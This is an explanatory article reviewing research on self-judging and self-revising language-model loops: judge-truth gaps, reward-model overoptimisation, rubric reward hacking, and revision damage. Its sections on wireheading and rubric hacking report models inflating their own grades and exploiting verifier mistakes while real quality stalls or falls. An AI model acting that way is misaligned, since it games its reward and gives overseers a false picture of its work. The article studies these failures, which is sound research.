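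### How wrong approvals create the gap

For systematic error, the simplest case is a judge that accepts or rejects answers that are either right or wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes the right answers that it doesn't reject and the wrong ones that it mistakenly accepts:

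pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the judge-truth gap, as Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives it:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

If 20 of 100 answers are right and the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.90, it accepts 72 of the 80 wrong answers on average. With a false-negative rate of 0.04, it rejects an average of 0.8 of the 20 right ones. The judged success rate therefore exceeds the true rate by 0.72 − 0.008, or 0.712, which makes it about 91% instead of 20%.

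The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, which is 0.80 here, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Even a judge that accepts every answer overstates success only by the share of answers that are wrong. This bound follows from arithmetic, although Zhou presents it as falsifiable. It is still useful for showing where the gap could be large. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, the judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 5 points. Experiments are needed to find out how close an actual loop comes to the bound.

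### Training on the judge's approval

Zhou's main experiment, from July 2026, used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, much as Yuan and colleagues had done with Llama 2, and repeated the cycle once. Zhou calls this self-play. A program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 separate test questions, and neither the judge nor the training used the program's results.

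The judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Since the judge was the same model being trained, it might have become more lenient. Zhou tested for this by having the original model judge wrong answers from different stages of training. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a sample of 128 questions, so the answers themselves had become more persuasive. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average, no more elaborate, and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

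A control run kept the same data and training method but rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap changed by less than 1 point. This is good evidence that rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation.

But Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning. The writer had to answer in a fixed format with its thinking mode switched off, which kept accuracy near 20%. The judge had at most 256 tokens for its verdict and explanation. The same model solved 93% of these problems when it could work through them before judging. The experiment therefore shows how large the gap can grow when the writer is weak and the judge has little room to reason. Someone using Qwen3-4B normally on school maths wouldn't see a gap nearly that large.

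The gap was much smaller when the model was usually right:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The judge slightly underrated the model on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. A hard benchmark doesn't necessarily produce a large gap either. On difficult competition-style maths problems, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on got 64% right and had a gap of only 0.086 before any training.

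Scores didn't always inflate, even when there was room for it. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, changing only the random seed. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and fell slightly in the other two. A developer who tried the method once and saw no problem could have been lucky. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, whose judge was strict from the start, accepting only 13% of wrong answers.

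### Choosing among sixteen programs

Zhou's test of best-of-N selection is closer to ordinary refinement loops because neither trains the model. Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning switched on, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. The programs were also checked with hidden unit tests, which run a program and check its output. The gap between the judge's approval and the test results was 0.20 with one program per problem and 0.588 when the judge chose from all 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

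This can happen even when the judge rejects most wrong programs. Suppose all 16 programs are wrong and the judge accepts each with 10% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, and the loop will return one it accepted. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar programs, which lowers the figure, but Qwen3-1.7B accepted far more than 10% of wrong programs.

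The gap also depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same programs, the gap was −0.106 under strict instructions and 0.722 under lenient ones, so neither number is a good measure of the programs' quality.

The answers in Zhou's study all came from small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. A frontier model would solve nearly all of the school maths problems, leaving little room for a gap between judge score and quality. But people tend to set up loops for work that a model doesn't get right at the first attempt, where the gap can be larger. Zhou also found that judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and that a capable judge caught most of them when it had to commit to its own answer first.

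### The same pattern in reward models

Researchers had measured this kind of failure before language models became common judges. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to select another model's outputs or to train that model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model's score as the measure of true quality, which avoided the expense of human raters. The researchers optimised outputs against other, imperfect reward models, using best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning (training by reward). The gold score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

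For reinforcement learning, a simple formula describes the curve:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

*d* measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. While *d* is small, the bracket is positive and further optimisation helps. As *d* grows, the log term shrinks the bracket, and the gold score peaks and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

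A 2026 update asks how high the peak can be. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly with

√(min(log M, K))

where *M* is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from and *K* is the amount of optimisation, equal to *d*² in the earlier formula. Once *K* passes log *M*, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks doing harm. More data helps only slowly, because doubling the gain would take about the fourth power of the original number of comparisons. In experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, the predicted dependence on data fitted well.

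Aouad and colleagues liken the process to picking the largest of many random draws using noisy comparisons. This is like the example of the six reports, except that the reports now differ in quality. Like the 2022 study, theirs used another reward model as the gold standard, so neither study shows that human readers would have noticed a decline at the same point.

### Models that set their own reward

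In Zhou's self-play, the model could earn a reward only by writing answers that the judge accepted. If training instead rewards a model for the grade it gives itself, the model can get the maximum reward more easily, by learning to give itself full marks whatever it wrote. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains through implanted electrodes.

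Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to write short summaries, do single-digit arithmetic and decide whether film reviews were positive. When Llama's own grades for its summaries served as the reward, the grades rose to about 0.95, but quality, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. Overlap reached about 0.20 when it was used as the reward instead.

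Good summaries can use different words from the reference, so an overlap of 0.05 doesn't mean that 95% of the summaries were bad. Subtracting one number from the other therefore exaggerates the gap. The difference between 0.05 and 0.20 is more informative because it compares the same measure under two kinds of training. It suggests that Llama had largely stopped learning the task. Mistral didn't do the same on arithmetic. It got 75% of the answers right, though it still inflated its grades.

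In another condition, the models graded themselves but the grades had no effect on training. They still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, but inflated their grades little or not at all on arithmetic and film reviews. Rewarding the grade made existing overconfidence much worse. Most refinement loops don't train the judge, so they don't offer this shortcut, but overconfidence about summaries would still affect their scores.

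### Rubrics and the qualities they leave out

Giving a judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria with weights, can make its scoring less impressionistic. The judge, or verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted total becomes the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) examines what happens when a model trains on such scores, and distinguishes two ways the score can rise without the answers getting better. The verifier may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric leaves out something important.

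Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics but had no part in the training. To detect verifier failure, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the verifier since the previous check that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the newly credited improvement came from the verifier's mistakes. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

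The verifier made fairly mundane mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferring a claim that the answer never made, or giving credit for being on the right topic. The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the mix of types was almost the same. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Someone watching only GPT-4o-mini's scores would have seen no sign that training should stop.

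Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. At intervals, they gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure usually stopped improving within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

Using a better verifier didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three-model panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

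The rubrics' contents suggest a reason. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good medical answer should mention than every way it could mislead. A model that keeps adding relevant-looking material will therefore gain more points than it loses. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics.

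*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as the compression of many qualities into a single score, which means very different answers can earn the same score. A valid proof and a convincing fabrication may both get full marks, and optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce.

The outside measure in the rubric study was a panel of other models, so it doesn't show directly what people would have thought. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the panel's preference for the untrained model came from overall judgments, which were not checked against experts in this way. Model judges are known to favour padded answers, but that bias would be expected to help the trained model, whose answers were much longer.

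### Using the judge as a gate

Supporters of refinement loops can reasonably reply to these results that revisions sometimes make work worse, so a judge that can reject them ought to be better than no judge. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for a loop in which one model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, revises an answer and compares the revision with the previous version. The loop stops when the model doesn't prefer the revision, or after ten rounds. The accepted answers then become training data for other models.

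Cayir and colleagues compared this loop with one that revised without a gate. Neither was clearly better after one or two rounds, but with more rounds the gated loop's answers won up to 72.5% of comparisons. The fifth revision beat the second 81% of the time with the gate and 33% of the time without it. These results support the idea that unchecked revision can make answers worse and that a gate helps, but GPT-4 judged the comparisons. GPT-4 was not the model used in the loop, which rules out the simplest kind of self-preference. However, it was still a language model with no correct answer to compare against, so it could have had the same bias toward certain kinds of writing as the gate.

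The paper's model comparisons give some reason to suspect this. Four judges preferred models trained on the refined data to models trained on the original data, with win rates between 61.6% and 72.1%. Llama 3.3-70B gave the highest rate for both model sizes tested. If it also refined the data, as in the paper's example, it was partly judging the results of its own preferences. The other three judges also preferred the models trained on refined data, so Llama's preference for its own output can't explain the whole result.

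Some of the study's evidence doesn't depend on a judge. On a task that asked for the acronym of a title, the gated loop got 81.2% right, compared with 74.8% for a single attempt. It also greatly improved accuracy when it started from deliberately wrong acronyms, and it cut the length of deliberately wordy answers by 52%. These are real gains on tasks where the faults are easy to see, but they are measured against a single attempt or a bad starting answer, so they don't show what the gate adds to revision alone.

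The gate was also least reliable when it had to stop the loop. When the same model repeated its comparisons with the answers in random order, it always chose the first revision over the original. On later revisions, its agreement with its earlier verdicts fell, reaching about 50%, or chance, for the choice between the last accepted answer and the one it had rejected. A gate that chooses at random accepts one more revision on average before it stops, and this loop would record that revision in its training data as an improvement.

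A gate can only block a decline that its judge detects. Xu and colleagues' translation loop had a gate too, and GPT-4's scores still rose while its translations got no better. To find out how much a gate protects quality, researchers would need to run the same loop with and without one and compare the results on a measure that neither loop uses. Cayir and colleagues had a suitable measure, acronym accuracy, but didn't report it for the loop without a gate.

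## Why revisers change work that was already good

Without a reliable check to reject changes that make a draft worse, revision is riskiest for good drafts, because they have few faults to fix and many strengths that an edit could damage. Models also tend to edit whatever they are given to review, whether or not it needs editing.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises all its answers. Its starting accuracy, *a*, is the share of first answers that were right. The repair rate, *c*, is the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and the damage rate, *d*, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Of all the answers, (1 − a) × c go from wrong to right and a × d go from right to wrong, so

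accuracy after revision = a + (1 − a) × c − a × d

Revision therefore helps only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × d.

The same reviser can raise accuracy when many answers start out wrong and lower it when most are already right. For example, a reviser might correct a fraction c = 0.30 of wrong answers and spoil a fraction d = 0.05 of right ones. If 60 of 100 answers start out right, it corrects 12 and spoils 3 on average, and accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.69. If 90 start out right, it corrects 3 and spoils 4.5 on average, and accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.885. It breaks even at a starting accuracy of c / (c + d), or about 0.86.

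Rearranging the rule gives c / d > a / (1 − a), which *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) proposes as a test of whether to keep revising. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that the required ratio rises steeply with starting accuracy. The repair rate (c) must be more than 3 times the damage rate (d) when starting accuracy (a) is 75%, and more than 19 times when it is 95%. At 95%, a reviser that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every mistake.

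Experiments can measure the two rates, but they can't refute the rule itself, because it is arithmetic. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) checked the answers of 29 open models against the correct ones before and after a single revision. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K's school maths problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

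One of the maths results resembles the invented example. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 of 1,319 answers right. It corrected 27 of the 99 wrong answers (27%) and changed 31 of the 1,220 right ones to wrong (2.5%), which left it with four fewer right answers. A limit on the length of its reasoning cut many of these attempts short, so the rates might differ without the limit.

Accuracy can also rise sharply even when revision spoils many right answers. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on the same problems while changing 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. It had started at only 17.4%, which is suspiciously low for this model on school maths. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that small models can seem to correct themselves when the second attempt merely puts the answer into a format the checker can read. Zhang recorded accuracy but no judge's scores, so the results show that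 revision did damage but not whether a judge would have missed it.

### Tests from 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Early papers on self-correction often reported large gains. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of these gains to how the experiments were designed. Two earlier methods had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so they never revised an answer that was already right, and their damage rate was zero. A real loop can't use this stopping rule without knowing the answers.

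With this help, GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where the wrong options often look relevant, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also ended with lower scores than they started with.

GPT-4's correct answers fell from 191 to 183 in the first round of revision. Only nine answers had been wrong to begin with, so Reitich calculated that the revision must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones. The published totals can't narrow that range, so Reitich recommends recording whether each answer is right before and after a revision.

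A poor first prompt can also make revision look useful. Self-Refine's revisions raised the score from 44% to 67% on a task that required a text to include a long list of concepts. But the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8%, and revising it with Self-Refine lowered the score to 75.1%.

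Debate had a similar problem. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, but a majority vote among the same number of answers scored 88.2%. All these results measure accuracy rather than a judge's opinion, and the models are now several generations old.

### Invented faults, wider scope and lack of restraint

*Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, April 2026), a paper from the AI company Nous Research, gives three reasons why repeated revision degrades good work. A critic told to find problems will report some even when there are none. Revisions add detail and material, so a document grows beyond the scope of the task. And models rarely decline to make changes, even when told to be conservative. The paper doesn't test the three causes separately, but other studies provide evidence on each.

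Invented faults are easiest to see in drafts that have no real ones. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested the correction of automatic speech transcripts with and without the audio. Correctors without the audio changed between 12.8% and 31.9% of the error-free transcripts in three collections of speech, even though their instructions were stricter than those for correctors with the audio, which made fewer changes. Some of the changes affected only spelling conventions, and the collections of natural speech contained few error-free transcripts. Still, a corrector that can't hear the recording has to go by what looks odd, so it can change odd phrases that the speaker actually said.

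The wording of the request to revise matters too. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers to yes/no questions. All five lowered accuracy on average, and the neutral wording did the least harm. Instructions that pushed the models harder to switch answers increased damage to correct answers more than repair of wrong ones.

Word counts are evidence of growing scope that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a 500-word startup pitch and then repeatedly criticise and revise it, and the pitch reached 932 words. On two other tasks, with limits of 500 and 600 words, this method and another that told the model to be a harsh critic produced documents of 1,467 to 2,773 words.

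Frontier models also make unnecessary changes to code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave five of them nearly correct programs and examined 530 repairs that worked but changed far more than necessary. The models had often replaced the program's way of handling data, added defensive checks or changed the form of the output. Telling them to preserve the original code helped. Such repairs are a problem even when they pass the tests, because someone still has to read and understand all the new code.

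Weaker models may cut text instead of adding it. Over 15 rounds of revision, Claude Haiku 3.5 shortened a policy from 331 words to 137 (59%), a sales plan from 205 to 78 (62%) and a pitch from 345 to 102 (70%). These are selected cases, not averages, and in the paper each comes from a different method. The summary that SHL0MS and Hermes Agent provide with their code attributes the whole range to the criticise-and-revise method.

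The sales plan is the best evidence that revisers lack restraint. Haiku 3.5 was told to make minimal improvements and preserve what worked, but it deleted well over half of the document.

A newer model showed the same tendency in a word game. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models play Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner find certain words and avoid others. Given a chance to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models' scores rose, so this was a problem with one model on one task. But a revision rate near 100% is a useful warning sign, since it is unlikely that nearly every first clue needed replacing.

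### Letting the original survive

SHL0MS and Hermes Agent designed their method, also called Autoreason, so that keeping the current draft is a real option. In each round, a critic lists problems with the current version, an author writes a revision, and a third agent combines the two. Three judges then rank the current version, the revision and the combination without knowing which is which. A version gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, and the current version wins ties. The loop ends when the current version wins two rounds in a row. Every agent starts in a new session.

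Only models judged the prose results. When Haiku 3.5 wrote the drafts, seven Sonnet 4 judges ranked Autoreason's final version first on all three tasks, each time with the maximum score of 42. The unrevised draft averaged 33.7, and four simpler revision methods averaged between 15.3 and 24.3. This supports the idea that revising without a gate can be worse than not revising at all.

This result is weaker evidence that Autoreason improved the writing. Sonnet 4 was also the judge inside the loop, so the final panel probably shared many of the preferences that steered the revisions. Model judges also tend to favor longer answers, and Autoreason's documents had grown while many of the competing versions had shrunk drastically.

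In a separate test on documents that Sonnet 4 wrote, the researchers cut all the final versions to 1,465 words. Autoreason beat three of the simpler methods 7–0 but lost 6–1 to the method that asked for minimal changes. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent have posted blinded materials for human raters but have not posted any human ratings.

Autoreason came last of five methods when Sonnet 4.6 designed a notification system with no limit on length. The loop ran for 50 rounds without stopping, and the current version survived only six of them because the loop's judges usually preferred the combination. A panel of seven judges then gave Autoreason's final version 7 points out of 35, compared with 31 for the criticise-and-revise version. This shows that the option to keep the current version protects little if the judges nearly always prefer something new. The panel didn't rank the first draft, so the scores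 don't show that Autoreason made it worse.

Several attempts to fix the problem failed. The researchers added another model to check whether each ranking reflected quality or just a preference for length and detail, but it kept confirming the judges' choices. When they required a new version to win by at least two points, the loop stopped after 15 rounds, but its output still ranked well below the output of three of the four simpler methods. They concluded that the judges' individual choices were reasonable but the document drifted over many rounds.

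Limiting the task worked better. On the 500-word pitch, which had to use eight fixed facts, Autoreason came first with 30 points to the runner-up's 27, though its 632-word pitch also broke the limit. It also won on a policy memo, but came third on an incident report that mostly involved filling in a template, where the instruction to make minimal changes did best.

Another way to protect good drafts is not to send them for revision in the first place. *The Calibration Floor* extends the break-even rule to loops that revise only the answers they flag as doubtful. If *u* is the share of wrong answers that the loop flags and *v* is the share of right answers that it flags,

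change in accuracy = (1 − a) × u × c − a × v × d

In the earlier example, the reviser started with an accuracy of 0.90 and lowered it by 0.015. If the loop instead revises only the answers it flags, and it flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, accuracy rises by 0.009, assuming the repair and damage rates are the same for flagged answers.

The flags may be poor in practice. Zhang trained classifiers to predict from a first answer whether revising it would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes/no questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier blocked the entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't always show that the test data were separate from the data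 used to tune the classifier.

### Bad criticism and bad editing

Revision can go wrong because the criticism is bad or because the reviser handles good criticism badly. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by using different sizes of model for writing, criticism and revision. The main experiment tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on planning meetings, summarising news, solving logic puzzles, speeding up programs and filling gaps in stories.

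The researchers kept the largest model as writer and critic and tried six sizes of refiner, the model that applies the criticism. Of the 30 pipelines, 12 scored lower after one revision than on their first draft. All 12 used one of the four smallest refiners. The quality measures came from outside the loop, although GPT-4 scored the story task. The study didn't record whether a judge inside the loop would have approved the worse versions.

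The researchers examined 50 failures of the smallest refiner by hand. In 41 of them, the refiner changed correct parts of the draft while trying to apply criticism that was not misleading. In one logic puzzle, for example, it received an accurate critique but altered entries that were already right. In the other nine, it followed bad advice.

Given the same draft and criticism, the largest refiner did better in all 50 cases, mostly by making only the required edits. These failures came from a very weak refiner, so 41 in 50 isn't an estimate for refinement loops in general. They do show that a refiner can damage the rest of a document even when the criticism is accurate.

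The size of the critic mattered much less. Even the smallest critic improved results by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the task, compared with asking for a revision without criticism. Larger critics found more errors, but the refiner didn't always use the extra information.

JETTS, the benchmark in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to contradict this. Six judge models criticised other models' answers to maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. The writer could revise up to nine times, and the judge then chose among all the versions. The study compared the result with the writer's unrevised default answer and with the judge's choice from ten answers written separately.

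No judge's criticism produced a net benefit. On a scale where 1 means matching the better of the two alternatives, the judges' averages ranged from 0.941 to 0.996. Revision sometimes beat one alternative but did not clearly beat both on any dataset.

The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that revising with criticism beats revising without it, while JETTS found that revising with criticism was no better than leaving the answer alone or using the computing for separate attempts. A critic can therefore make revision less harmful and still not make it better than those alternatives.

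Zhou and colleagues also read more than 100 refinements. Judges gave high scores to wrong answers that were easy to follow, so their feedback didn't prompt the writer model to correct them. They also criticised minor points of style in fully correct answers, and the resulting revisions sometimes made a right answer wrong. Llama 3.1 8B revised more than any other writer, but judges choosing among its versions at the end most often picked the original. Most of the benchmark's quality measures used known answers or tests rather than model opinions. But the judges were specialised models from 2024 or earlier, and current frontier models may write more useful criticism.

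### Whether stronger models outgrow the problem

A stronger model should be better at recognising when its work is good. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent argue that this removes much of the harm from revision, and their main evidence comes from 150 competitive programming problems. The revising methods could see the results of public tests, and the final scores below come from hidden tests.

| Model | Without revision | Criticise and revise | Autoreason |
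|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 38% | 35% | 40% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4 | 59% | 58% | 64% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 74% | 77% |

Critique and revision lowered Haiku 3.5's score by three points and raised Haiku 4.5's by one. This fits the argument, but three points is only four or five problems, too few to rule out chance. Autoreason raised Haiku 4.5's score on the public tests from 71% to 75% but did not improve its score on the hidden tests.

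The paper also has inconsistencies that affect this comparison. Its model list gives a Haiku 3.5 identifier for the runs it reports as Haiku 4.5. The jump in scores suggests the list is wrong, but the paper doesn't confirm this. It also defines the option without revision as the best of six separate attempts, yet reports another best-of-six result for Haiku 3.5 of only 31%. Because the baseline isn't simply the first draft, the scores don't show how often revision broke a working program.

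Stav and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tracked individual answers from newer models. Revision improved the average score across the five models on every task. The table shows results for Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini Pro models on three of the tasks, with repair and damage rates calculated from the published breakdown. For the logic formulas, a model must find a set of true and false values that satisfies a list of conditions. The reasoning and expert questions are multiple choice.

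| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Haiku 4.5, reasoning questions | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning questions | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
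| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

Only the gains on logic formulas were statistically significant. A model can check a proposed solution to a formula by substituting the values, so it can confirm that a right answer needs no change. Checking is harder on the other two tasks. Haiku 4.5 changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones on each of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same with over a quarter of its right answers to the expert questions.

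On the expert questions, Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and still improved overall. The break-even rule explains this, because Haiku 4.5 started with so few right answers that it had little to lose. Many of those answers may also have been lucky guesses, which a second guess would often change.

Gemini 3 Pro had a much lower damage rate than Haiku 4.5 on the reasoning questions. However, because it started at 84% accuracy, its repair rate had to be more than five times its damage rate to break even. The actual ratio was about seven, and accuracy rose by one point. Better models seem to do less damage, but they also have less to gain from another round.

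The mistakes that more accurate models still make may be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, both less accurate, corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. At DeepSeek's accuracy and correction rate, revision would lower the score if it made more than about 1.1% of the right answers wrong.

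When revising code, a loop can keep the damage rate low by skipping any program that passes its tests. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repeated self-repair improved all seven tested models on both coding benchmarks. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

The evidence that newer models handle revision better comes mainly from tasks with definite answers. Stav and colleagues didn't test long-form writing, where a model has no solution to check and Sonnet 4.6's revisions ran to several times the word limit.

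## How damage builds up over many edits

In a long loop, a model revises its own revisions dozens of times, so losses that would matter little individually can add up. A judge that compares each version only with the previous one can approve every revision even as the text gets worse overall.

### How a judge can approve every step

Suppose a shop uses a loop to make its returns policy easier to read.

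| Version | Text | Detail lost in this edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | With a receipt, you can return an item for a full refund within 30 days of delivery, or within 60 days if it arrived faulty. | |
| 1 | With a receipt, you can return an item for a full refund within 30 days, or within 60 days if it arrived faulty. | When the period starts |
| 2 | You can return an item for a full refund within 30 days, or within 60 days if it arrived faulty. | The need for a receipt |
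| 3 | You can return an item for a refund within 30 days, or 60 if it arrived faulty. | That the refund is full |
| 4 | You can return an item for a refund within 30 to 60 days. | Which deadline applies |

Each version is shorter and simpler than the one before, so a judge that scores clarity will prefer the newer one every time. But customers can't work out their deadline from version 4, which the judge never compared with version 0.

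This can happen even if the judge gives weight to accuracy. It may detect that an edit removed a detail and still prefer the new sentence because it is clearer. After four such edits, the text has lost four details. Comparing version 4 with version 0 would expose the total loss, unless the judge gave accuracy no weight. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent similarly attributed Autoreason's drift over 50 rounds to choices that each seemed reasonable.

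Step-by-step checking works for anything the checker counts exactly, provided it rejects every edit that makes the count worse, even if the edit improves something else. For example, if the loop rejects every edit that adds a spelling mistake, the last version can't have more spelling mistakes than the first, but it can still be worse in every other respect.

### Measuring the loss without a judge

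*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures accumulated damage without a judge or a reference answer. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, uses edits that a second instruction can reverse. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original accounts, so any difference in content is damage.

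The benchmark covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, Python programming, crystallography and music notation. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the content of two documents and ignores harmless differences in form. The program for recipes, for example, accepts a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but heavily penalises a change to 800 g.

Nineteen models each made 20 edits, or ten round trips, to real documents a few thousand tokens long. Each edit took place in a new session that also included related documents the edit didn't need. The table shows how much of the original content survived for the three best models and for GPT-4o, an older model. A severe failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

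| Model | Content left after 2 edits | Content left after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure | Share of loss from severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Python was the main exception, and 17 models preserved the programs almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

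Longer documents lost more of their content. In a separate test with GPT 5.4, 91% of the content survived 20 edits in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60% survived in documents of 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens reduced the surviving share by 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20, so a short trial would greatly understate the effect of length.

Damage continued beyond 20 edits, but more slowly. After 100 edits, GPT 5.4 had preserved less than 60%. Varied edits seemed to do more damage than repeated ones. In another test, GPT 5.4 preserved 67% when it cycled through different kinds of edit and 87% when it repeated the same kind.

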